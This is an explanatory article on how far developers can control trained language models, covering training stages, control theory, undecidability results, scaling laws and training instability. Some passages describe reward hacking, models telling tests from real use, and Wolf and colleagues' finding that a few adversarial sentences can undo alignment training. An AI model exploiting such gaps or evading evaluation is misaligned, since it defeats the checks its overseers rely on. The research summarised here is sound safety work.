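# Controllability of Machine Learning Training and Deployment

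## What is being controlled when a model is trained and deployed

In machine learning, controllability is the degree to which developers' choices can make a system behave as they want and keep it behaving that way once people are using it. (Control engineers use the word in a stricter, mathematical sense, which concerns whether some sequence of inputs can move a system from one given state to another.) Controllability is a subject of study because developers do not write the behaviour of these systems directly. Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction, but in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, developers write a procedure that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the patterns the system then relies on come from this adjustment, not from hand-written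 code.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that compared with designing software "you're sort of growing it". The comparison is fair, although developers make many decisions during a training run, the complete process from a starting point to a final model. Following one model through its run shows where those decisions stop.

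The model here is Instella-MoE. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents it stage by stage, with settings, data and intermediate versions. Instella-MoE is far smaller than the leading commercial models, whose makers keep the equivalent details private.

### Parameters, activations and the random start

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and Instella-MoE has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens. The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a parameter, or weight. Instella-MoE has 16 billion parameters. Each token uses only 2.8 billion of them, because most layers contain 64 alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to six of them. The developers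 set those counts and added a correction that keeps the number of tokens sent to each expert roughly equal. They did not assign a subject to any expert, and the router's parameters were learned in training like the rest.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They change with the input, while the parameters stay the same from one question to the next. In Instella-MoE, each token passes through 27 layers as a list of 2,048 activations.

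Before training, a model's parameters are set to random values. The computer generates them from a seed, an integer that fixes its whole sequence of pseudo-random numbers, so the same seed reproduces the same starting values. A seed can also fix the order of the data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated part of the training of the open model OLMo 2, using its 576 data files in the order given by seed 42. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another, but the choice can affect the trained model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) counts sensitivity to the starting weights and to the data among the basic properties of neural network training.

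### Loss, gradient and the update rule

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. For Instella-MoE the text was 7.1 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and science. At every position the model gives a probability to the token that really comes next, and the loss measures how badly it did:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p_θ(wᵢ₊₁ | w₁, …, wᵢ)

Here θ is the full list of parameters, N is the number of positions, wᵢ is the token at position i, and the sum Σ runs over positions 1 to N. The term p_θ is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the next token given the ones before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the cross-entropy loss in this form. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in Instella-MoE's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8. By the end of pretraining, Instella-MoE's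 loss was near 1.7, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 0.18 for the correct token.

To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient, written ∇L: a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the entries in one pass backwards through the network. The program then moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

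θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) is the parameter list after t updates, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a toy model might have a single parameter and the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 1 the gradient is −4. With η = 0.1 the new value is 1.4, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. With η = 1.1 the new value is 5.4, which overshoots the best value, θ = 3, and raises the loss to 5.76.

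People choose the learning rate η, the form of the loss L, and the training data. They also choose the distribution from which the parameters' starting values are randomly drawn. The arithmetic determines everything after that. The update rule has no term for honesty, caution, or any other trait, so a trait can enter pretraining only through the text the model is trained to predict.

Real training runs use a more complicated version of this rule. Computing the gradient over the whole collection at each step would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues used batches of 4,096 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, for roughly 420,000 updates. Their optimiser, AdamW, scales the step for each parameter separately, using running averages of past gradients and their squares. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 2,000 updates, stayed there for most of the run and fell to a tenth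 of that at the end.

During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment. Continuing a run faithfully also requires the optimiser's averages, because two runs with the same parameters but different averages will generally take different next steps. The OLMo 2 researchers loaded both the parameters and the averages from the published checkpoint and reset the update counter to zero.

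### From a predictor of text to a released system

After pretraining, a model can continue a text, which is not the same as answering a question. Jurafsky and Martin describe two further stages: instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) and alignment with people's preferences, often by reinforcement learning. Developers now divide this work into more stages. Liu and colleagues report the following settings.

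| Stage | What the developers supplied | What drives the updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens of general text and code | Probability of the next token | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mid-training | About 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics, code and reasoning | Probability of the next token | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | About 214 billion tokens in sequences of 65,536 | Probability of the next token | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
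| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.9 million example conversations | Probability of the next token | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Preference optimisation | 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse response | Margin of the better response over the worse | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts with checkable instructions | Score from a checking program | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The choices can be indirect as early as mid-training. The team trained three versions on slightly different mixtures of data, then averaged each parameter across the three to produce one model.

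Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but trains the model on requests followed by good responses. The developers choose the examples, but the update rule determines what the model learns from them. The model may learn a way of reasoning, or a habit of phrasing that happens to recur across the examples. For a final batch of 512,000 examples, Liu and colleagues also automated part of the selection. One language model identified wrong answers from the model being trained and described training data that might help. A larger one turned those notes into search queries, which retrieved many of the examples from a pool.

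Preference optimisation trains a model on two responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Someone has to decide which response is preferred. In this case, the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the other from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, so model size was used in place of a judgement of quality.

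Reinforcement learning does not use example answers. In each of 1,400 steps, Instella-MoE produced eight responses to each of 64 prompts, a program checked whether they met the stated constraints, and the update made the higher-scoring responses in each group of eight more likely. The developers choose the prompts and write the check, but the training process determines which way of passing it becomes common. That can be one the developers did not intend, a failure known as reward hacking. This round produced a model specialized in following instructions. In the last stage, the general model wrote its own responses, and training pushed its token probabilities towards the specialist's on instruction prompts and towards the earlier general model's on all others.

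Developers make further decisions when they release a model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. The team published a charter of principles meant to guide the models' behaviour. They also require people to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the models, which gives the team a record of acceptance and a way to send deployers updates. A flag in each request determines whether a model reasons at length or answers directly, using the same parameters either way.

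Whoever runs a model makes similar choices. The operator can write a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's prompt. Both prompts change the model's activations but not its parameters. The sampling temperature is applied later, when the program divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens by this number before turning them into probabilities. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.95. Changing either the parameters or the way the model is run can therefore change the behaviour people see.

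### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A developer who says that training "worked" may mean that the loss fell. A lower loss shows only that the model matches the training signal more closely. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that opens with "The professor said that" and continues with "he". If the training text often continues that way, a model lowers its loss by associating professors with male pronouns. That association improves its predictions but makes it a worse assistant, at least for anyone who wants even-handed answers.

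The second aim is to make the model behave as intended on tested inputs. Developers check this with behavioural evaluations, in which they give the model inputs held out from training and score its outputs. MMLU, a standard example, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Other evaluations count how often a model refuses a dangerous request or flatters a user who is wrong. A good score establishes what the model did on those inputs under those conditions, provided the questions had not leaked into the training data. Barez and colleagues note that such leaks are increasingly hard to prevent when the data come from the whole web.

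Most people want a deployed system to meet the third aim, chosen behaviour on inputs that nobody tested. Suppose one model has learned to refuse harmful requests, and another has learned to refuse requests that contain certain alarming words. If every harmful request in the test contains such a word and no harmless one does, the two models get identical scores. They behave differently when a user rephrases a harmful request to avoid those words. Barez and colleagues point out that very different internal computations can produce the same outputs, and that test outputs cannot identify which computation a model has learned. Inputs in use also differ from those in the test (distribution shift), and some models can distinguish a test from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict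 usefulness or risk afterwards.

Test results are evidence of how a model will behave on untested inputs. The evidence is stronger the more closely the tests resemble real use, and when the method the model used to reach its answers also works on the untested inputs.

### What control would require

A developer who wants a model that does not flatter its users first needs a way to measure flattery. Training computes the loss at every update, but measuring flattery requires a definition, a set of test conversations and a judge. Even well-defined skills can be hard to measure when the measurement would be useful. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, wanted to choose training data by trying it on small models, but such models score no better than chance on some tests. For those decisions, they used a finer measure, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

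Researchers disagree somewhat about how deep the measurement has to go. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out that engineers learned to control jet engines and chemical plants without fully understanding them, by measuring a few relevant quantities and correcting them as they drifted. Barez and colleagues argue that measuring outputs alone is not enough, and want methods that examine the computation inside the model. The two positions are partly compatible, since a sensor can be placed inside the network. But jet engine engineers know which temperatures and speeds matter and have gauges for them, whereas nobody can yet measure flattery or honesty in a model as reliably. The analogy therefore supports a research programme better than it supports a claim that models can already be controlled.

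The developer must also be able to predict what a choice will do before committing to it. At present, developers make many of these choices by trying several options and selecting among the results. For supervised fine-tuning of their largest model, Ettinger and colleagues compared four learning rates in parallel, and they say that the theory of post-training (the stages after pretraining that shape behaviour) is too undeveloped to make such searches unnecessary. These comparisons require extra training runs and give developers some control over the traits they score, but none over traits that no one thought to include. Even researchers who can inspect every weight at every training step may still not understand how the network learned, a problem Stein and Raidl call "learning opacity".

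A developer who can measure flattery and foresee that the next stage of training will increase it still needs to find something to change that will reduce it. A single update can alter any of the model's billions of parameters, and politeness, agreement and helpfulness may share many of them, so reducing flattery can make the model curt or contrary. A usable change has to produce the wanted effect without doing too much damage to the model's other behavior.

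Finally, the result has to last. Further training, a new system prompt or a kind of user the tests did not include can undo it. Barez and colleagues observe that if the developer keeps updating the model after release, her evaluation describes an earlier version of it. Amo Alonso and Pavone add that the right behaviour often depends on the user, the task and the setting, and that no training procedure, however careful, can list all of those in advance. They conclude that part of the control has to act while the model runs, by measuring its internal state and correcting it.

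## The formal meaning of controllability and the limits it implies

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, and it defines exactly what it means to measure and to steer a system. A system's state is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. Inputs are the quantities an operator can set, and outputs are the quantities she can measure. In a heated room, the state might be the air and wall temperatures, the input might be the heater's power, and the output might be one thermometer's reading.

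For a linear system that moves in discrete time steps, the equations are

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

where x is the state, with n entries, u is the input and y is the output. The matrix A determines how the state changes on its own, B how the inputs act on it, and C which combinations of its entries the instruments read.

The reachable set from a starting state contains every state that some sequence of inputs can bring the system to. A system is controllable if the reachable set from any starting state contains every possible state. *Controllability of continuous networks and a kernel-based learning approximation* (Herty, Segala and Visconti, 2024) uses this definition for neural networks. A system is observable if an operator who knows the inputs can work out the starting state from the outputs. Controllability means only that suitable inputs exist, and the operator may still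 have no way to find them or lack the resources to use them.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test for linear systems. Such a system is controllable exactly when

rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state immediately, and the columns of AB are where those pushes have moved one step later. After n steps, no new directions can appear. Similarly, the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

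In training, the state consists of the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps. The inputs are the data, the reward and the learning rate, and the outputs are the loss and the evaluation scores. The developer changes the parameters only through the update rule.

### A model with two parameters

A very small model shows what can go wrong. It predicts w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts from w = (0, 0.7). Every training input is (1, 0), with target 2. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient is (w₁ − 2, 0), and with a step size of 0.5 each update is

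w₁ ← w₁ − 0.5(w₁ − 2)

w₂ ← w₂

The first parameter takes the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2, while w₂ stays at its starting value of 0.7. The model's output for the input (0, 1) is w₂, so the starting point determines it and the data have no effect on it, however long training lasts. Another random seed would give a different output with the same final loss.

The system still fails Kalman's test if the developer can pick a new target at every step. With the target as the input u, A is the diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 1, and B is the column (0.5, 0). Then AB is (0.25, 0), a multiple of B, so the rank is 1 rather than 2. The reachable set is the line w₂ = 0.7. Testing does not reveal the problem if the test inputs are also (1, 0), because C is then the row (1, 0) and the observability rank is also 1. The developer would see a loss near zero and nearly perfect test scores.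 Adding training examples and tests with the input (0, 1) raises both ranks to 2.

A deep network is not linear, so Kalman's test applies to it only approximately, near a particular setting of the parameters. The network also uses the same parameters for every input, so training it on one kind of question usually changes its answers to others, and those answers may change in ways nobody chose.

### What mathematicians have proved about neural differential equations

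Some exact controllability results do exist for nonlinear networks. They concern residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the numbers it receives. If there are many layers and each correction is small, the passage through the network resembles continuous motion, and a neural differential equation describes it:

dx/dt = W(t) σ(A(t)x + b(t))

Time t now stands for depth in the network, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike in training, the state x is a data point moving through the layers, and the weights W, A and b are the inputs. A controllability theorem about this equation therefore concerns what some choice of weights could do, whether or not training would produce those weights.

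*Neural ODE control for classification, approximation and transport* (Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua, 2021) proves that, given N distinct points in two or more dimensions and N distinct targets, a single schedule of weights can carry every point exactly to its own target. The number of times the weights must change grows in proportion to N. All the points pass through the same weights, so moving one could displace the others. The proof avoids this by using the fact that ReLU is zero for negative inputs, which allows the weights to hold the points on one side of a chosen plane still while moving those on the other side in a chosen direction. Repeating this step puts the points in place one at a time. The method fails in one dimension because points on a line cannot pass each other.

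Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua point out that the nonlinearity is essential. Without it, a network cannot be controlled through its bias b alone for more than one data point, because the bias adds the same amount to every point and so never affects the gap between two of them. This contradicts a result stated by Herty and colleagues, that a network with no nonlinearity is controllable through its bias alone. Their version for very large datasets avoids the problem by letting the bias depend on each point and its target, but the target is not available when the network is given a new input.

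For very large datasets, mathematicians replace the individual points with a continuous density, an approximation called the mean-field limit. Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua prove that suitable weights can reshape the density of the inputs into a desired density of outputs, to any desired accuracy. *Neural ODE Control for Trajectory Approximation of Continuity Equation* (2022) extends this result to the whole path. It proves that suitable weights can make the density follow, as closely as desired, the motion that any given Lipschitz vector field would produce (roughly, a field whose arrows never change abruptly from place to place).

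These theorems are good evidence that a lack of suitable weights is not the main obstacle to control. They help less with finding those weights, because the proofs construct them from a complete list of points and targets, whereas training must use gradient descent. A point not on the list ends up wherever the motions designed for the listed points take it.

Saying what the targets should be is harder than reaching a known set of parameters. In the two-parameter model, the developer can reach any chosen w\* in one update by training on the input x = w\* − w with the target 2 + w·x, which adds exactly x to w. With a large model, she could copy the known numbers into a file. But nobody knows which 16 billion numbers would make Instella-MoE an honest assistant, so developers have to specify behaviour instead. Their examples, written rules and reward programs cover a tiny part of the model's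 more than 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 4,096 tokens. Generalisation determines how the model behaves on the rest, although some researchers try to influence it by choosing data that shape a model's internal structure.

### Perrier's alignment control stack

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI developers should make control theory central to their work and agree on a map of where each safeguard acts. The proposed map, the "alignment control stack", has ten layers: physical infrastructure, system software, AI framework, model architecture, training process, behavioural output, interpretability, preference and reward, multi-agent and social interaction, and societal impact. Each layer has its own measurements and means of control. For instance, at the physical layer, engineers measure temperature and power and adjust voltage. At the training layer, developers measure loss curves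 and gradient sizes, and choose the data, objective and learning rate.

Perrier arranges these in a stack because a failure in one layer can undermine a safeguard in another. For example, badly chosen training data can make a good output filter less effective. Likewise, a guarantee about a model's outputs must account for both random sampling and uncertainty about the parameters that training produced. This advice is useful for a company where separate teams handle data, training and filtering.

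The mathematical part of the proposal is less convincing. Perrier illustrates it with a toy model of two layers:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is the parameters, u is the optimiser's update, and y is a single score, such as one for toxicity. The terms ξ and v are random noise, and c is a known list of coefficients that converts the parameters into the score. Standard theory then provides a controller that estimates the parameters from the scores and computes the next update from that estimate.

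This model assumes most of what a developer would want to establish. The update u has a separate entry for every parameter, so the system passes Kalman's test, but a real developer can move the parameters only in directions that her data and update rule produce. The system is not observable, because A is the identity matrix and the rows C, CA, CA² and so on all equal cᵀ. The observability matrix has rank 1, so in a model the size of Instella-MoE the score would carry information about only one direction out of 16 billion. Developers can read the parameters directly from a checkpoint, but they lack c, or any other formula that converts parameters into behaviour across all prompts.

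Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too complex for such methods, and replies that stochastic and robust control exist to handle uncertainty. But robust control requires a bound on the error in the engineer's model of the system, and nobody has such a bound for a language model's behaviour on new inputs. Perrier also addresses the objection that models will exploit any formal objective, and correctly replies that every method based on optimisation has this problem, but that does not make it less serious.

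The paper reports no experiments, and many of the controls it lists are already common, including early stopping, output filters and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Its practical contribution is a checklist of what the developer measures, can change and assumes for each safeguard. The mathematics may be more useful for correcting activations at run time, the approach Amo Alonso and Pavone favour.

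### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Other researchers doubt that better methods could ever be enough. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

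To show what control might mean, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a toilet. Under delegated control, nobody gives an order, and the car stops at a gym because its software predicts that the passenger would benefit from exercise. He concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety. People who keep control can give malicious or contradictory orders, and if the machine decides, people are no longer in control.

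The conclusion depends on how strict a standard one applies. Yampolskiy holds that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake, so he counts any remaining danger as failure. By ordinary engineering standards, a car that obeys the order to stop but waits for a safe place combines control and safety quite well. Failure in the worst case also would not imply failure in easier cases, which he leaves for future work. He has a stronger case when he complains that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved.

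### Rice's theorem and systems built to be provable

Rice's theorem, from 1953, proves that one narrower task is impossible. The theorem covers any property that depends on what a program computes, not how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Never gives a harmful answer" is one example.

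*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a contradiction. Suppose a verifier could read any model's code and correctly report whether all its answers were acceptable. A programmer could then write a model that runs the verifier on its own code, gives a bad answer if the report is "aligned", and gives only good answers if the report is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong about this model in either case, so no such verifier can exist.

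The argument assumes all possible programs, with unlimited memory and running time, and a judge, which is a computable function that marks each answer as acceptable or not. A network with a fixed number of layers is much more limited because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If its input has L bits, a developer could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, so the question is decidable for that network, although checking all of the roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs is infeasible. Rice's theorem also leaves open whether a developer can prove something about a particular system she designed with a proof in mind.

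Melo and colleagues recommend this route. A developer starts from components that provably have the wanted property and combines them only in ways that provably preserve it, so every system she builds has the property too. Their simplest example is a filter. The judge examines each output of a model, and the program replaces any output it rejects with a standard answer that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore never releases an output that the judge rejects. The value of this guarantee depends on how accurately the judge tests for the wanted property, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. For example, a programmer can't write an exact test for flattery, as she can for whether a number lies between 0 and 1.

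Melo and colleagues discuss a further difficulty with agents in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. An agent runs a model in a loop, so it may never stop even though each call to the model does. A judge that examines single outputs also provides no guarantee about a long sequence of them. The researchers propose a counter that forces the agent to halt after a fixed number of steps. They add that halting makes it possible to check whether a system is aligned but does not make it aligned.

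Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that halting is not enough. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked, though this may be impractical. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to prove that when a system rewrites its own code, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will keep a safety property. He concludes that a system can be permanently certified only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

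That last step goes further than the proof. The theorem assumes a rule of self-modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that accepts a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety does not meet that assumption. A system could therefore keep changing under such a rule and remain certified, but it would have to reject every improvement that nobody can prove safe.

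### How far training can suppress a behaviour

Most developers do not attempt proofs of this kind. They train a model until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a limit on what that can achieve. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Alignment training makes α small. A prompt can make it large again, because each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts the model's predictions towards P₋. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by e^β on average, the odds after n sentences are about αe^(βn). They become even at n = (1/β) ln(1/α).

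The full theorem guarantees that some prompt of (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad part's level, or below it. This is worrying because the prompt length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. With α at one in a billion and β at 5, about four sentences make the odds even. If training made the bad part a thousand times rarer still, an attacker would need only one or two more.

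Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model. They trained a copy to be disagreeable and had it write prompts for the original, which became disagreeable after roughly three sentences. An aligning system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in its pretrained version, and conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. The disagreeable copy was a stand-in for P₋, which nobody knows how to extract, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show how many sentences a current model would withstand.

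The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. The requirement on P₋ is demanding, since a real model's bad tendencies may appear only in some contexts. The assumption about α is easier to accept. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward minus λ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting distribution π₀. The ideal solution gives each response y a probability proportional to

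π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ)

where r(y) is the reward. The exponential is never zero, so every response that was possible before training remains possible. A response whose reward is lower than another's by 10λ becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to it, but does not disappear. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) approaches the question from the other side and works out the best result that any alignment algorithm could achieve with a given reward and starting model.

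Sampling several answers and keeping the best one helps little. Wolf and colleagues prove that choosing among n answers lengthens the guaranteed prompt by only (ln n)/β sentences, which for a thousand answers and β = 5 is again between one and two. Their theorems do not cover a filter that can withhold every answer, or a limit on prompt length shorter than the attack. The theorems also assume that the weights are frozen and that a user can affect the model only through text, so Wolf and colleagues recommend work on methods that act inside the model while it runs.

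## Predicting and stabilising a training run

Developers control pretraining loss better than anything else in training. They can forecast a large run's final loss from much smaller runs, and they have methods for keeping the large run stable. Their forecasts of what the finished model will be able to do are less reliable.

### Scaling laws for the loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that go into training it. Researchers fit it to small runs and use it to predict larger ones. A common version is

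L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the final loss on held-out text and C is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in the run. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer spent, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constants A and α depend on the data, the architecture and the training settings.

Suppose ten times the compute halves the reducible loss from 0.8 to 0.4. Then 10^(−α) = 0.5, so the exponent α is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. Another tenfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss again, to 0.2. If the irreducible loss E is 1.6, the total loss falls from 2.4 to 2.0 to 1.8.

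The forecast depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. The first two losses, 2.4 and 2.0, also fit E = 1.0. In that case the reducible loss falls from 1.4 to 1.0, and the formula predicts a third loss of 1.71 instead of 1.8. Before relying on the curve, developers therefore train several small models of increasing size and check it against the largest.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made these laws well known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters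 and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), developers usually track the share of problems a model solves, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

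R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, R_max is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With R₀ = 0.2, R_max = 0.6 and B = 1, the model solves 40% of the problems at C_mid, 50% at three times that compute and 56% at nine times.

In their largest test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are chips used to train these models). They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result mainly concerns problems like those the model was trained on.

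Khatri and colleagues also found that training recipes have different ceilings. Computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas changing the order of the data mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better with a small amount of compute did worse with a large amount, so a developer who compares two recipes after equally short runs can choose the wrong one.

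A short run reveals little about the ceiling, because many ceilings fit a curve that has not begun to flatten. Several groups instead fit a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both formulas and found their forecasts highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but more variable in coding and planning. Pretraining forecasts extrapolate much further.

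Developers must also decide how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move and small models already play reasonably well. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles. Their law for the score after RL is

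R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L_pt is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for RL. The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase. A lower pretraining loss went with a higher score after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.99 at the largest reference amount. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster.

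For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Shen and colleagues saw the same relation between loss and later score in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. They tested only that size, so how best to divide the budget for a much larger language model remains uncertain.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

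These forecasts assume that every run uses good settings, but the best learning rate for a small model is often too high for a large one, because each update can change the output of a wider layer more. Each output of a layer is a sum of n products, one for each input. AdamW, the optimiser described earlier, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and many of these moves push the sum in the same direction, so one update can change the output by about nη. Doubling the layer's width doubles this change, and halving the learning rate cancels the increase.

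In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out such rules for every kind of layer. Their scheme, maximal update parametrisation (μP), specifies how starting values and learning rates should change with width so that the best settings stay nearly the same across widths. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the full pretraining run.

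Another method is to find the best settings at several small scales and extrapolate them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best batch size and learning rate in RL follow power laws in compute. Both methods still need testing, since basic μP deals only with width, and changing the depth, batch size or data can shift the best settings again.

### Loss spikes and collapse

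Even with well-chosen settings, the loss can suddenly jump. It may recover within a few hundred updates or not at all. One common cause lies in attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. If the scores that determine those weights grow too large, nearly all the weight falls on a single token and the gradients become erratic. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023), so developers can study it with little compute.

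The data also contribute to loss spikes, but only in combination with the state of the model. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues report in *PaLM* (2022) that the loss of Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, spiked about 20 times. They went back to a checkpoint from about 100 updates before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike occurred.

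Later teams have prevented most loss spikes instead of repairing them. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike. After each update, its method checks the largest attention score in each part of the model and, if that score exceeds 100, shrinks the weights that produced it. The OLMo 2 team normalised the numbers used to compute attention scores and removed documents with long repeated sequences from the training data.

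In RL, small numerical differences between the program that generates the model's answers and the program that computes the updates can also distort training. Khatri and colleagues' recipe reduces this mismatch by computing the model's last layer more precisely.

In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a common pattern in such failures. They disturbed training, for example by briefly raising the learning rate, adding noise to the weights or flipping the gradient. In a simulated running task, one jump in the learning rate permanently ruined a run of PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Two other algorithms, SAC and TD3, had reached similar scores but remained stable after the same jump, so a good score is poor evidence that a run is robust.

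Zhang and colleagues use "low-dimensional" to mean that a few numbers can describe how close a run is to failure, even though the model has a huge number of parameters. They found that various disturbances all made the gradients from different batches stop pointing in a common direction. What happened next varied a great deal. For example, flipping the gradient produced a spike about 30 times as intense as the one produced by adding noise to the weights.

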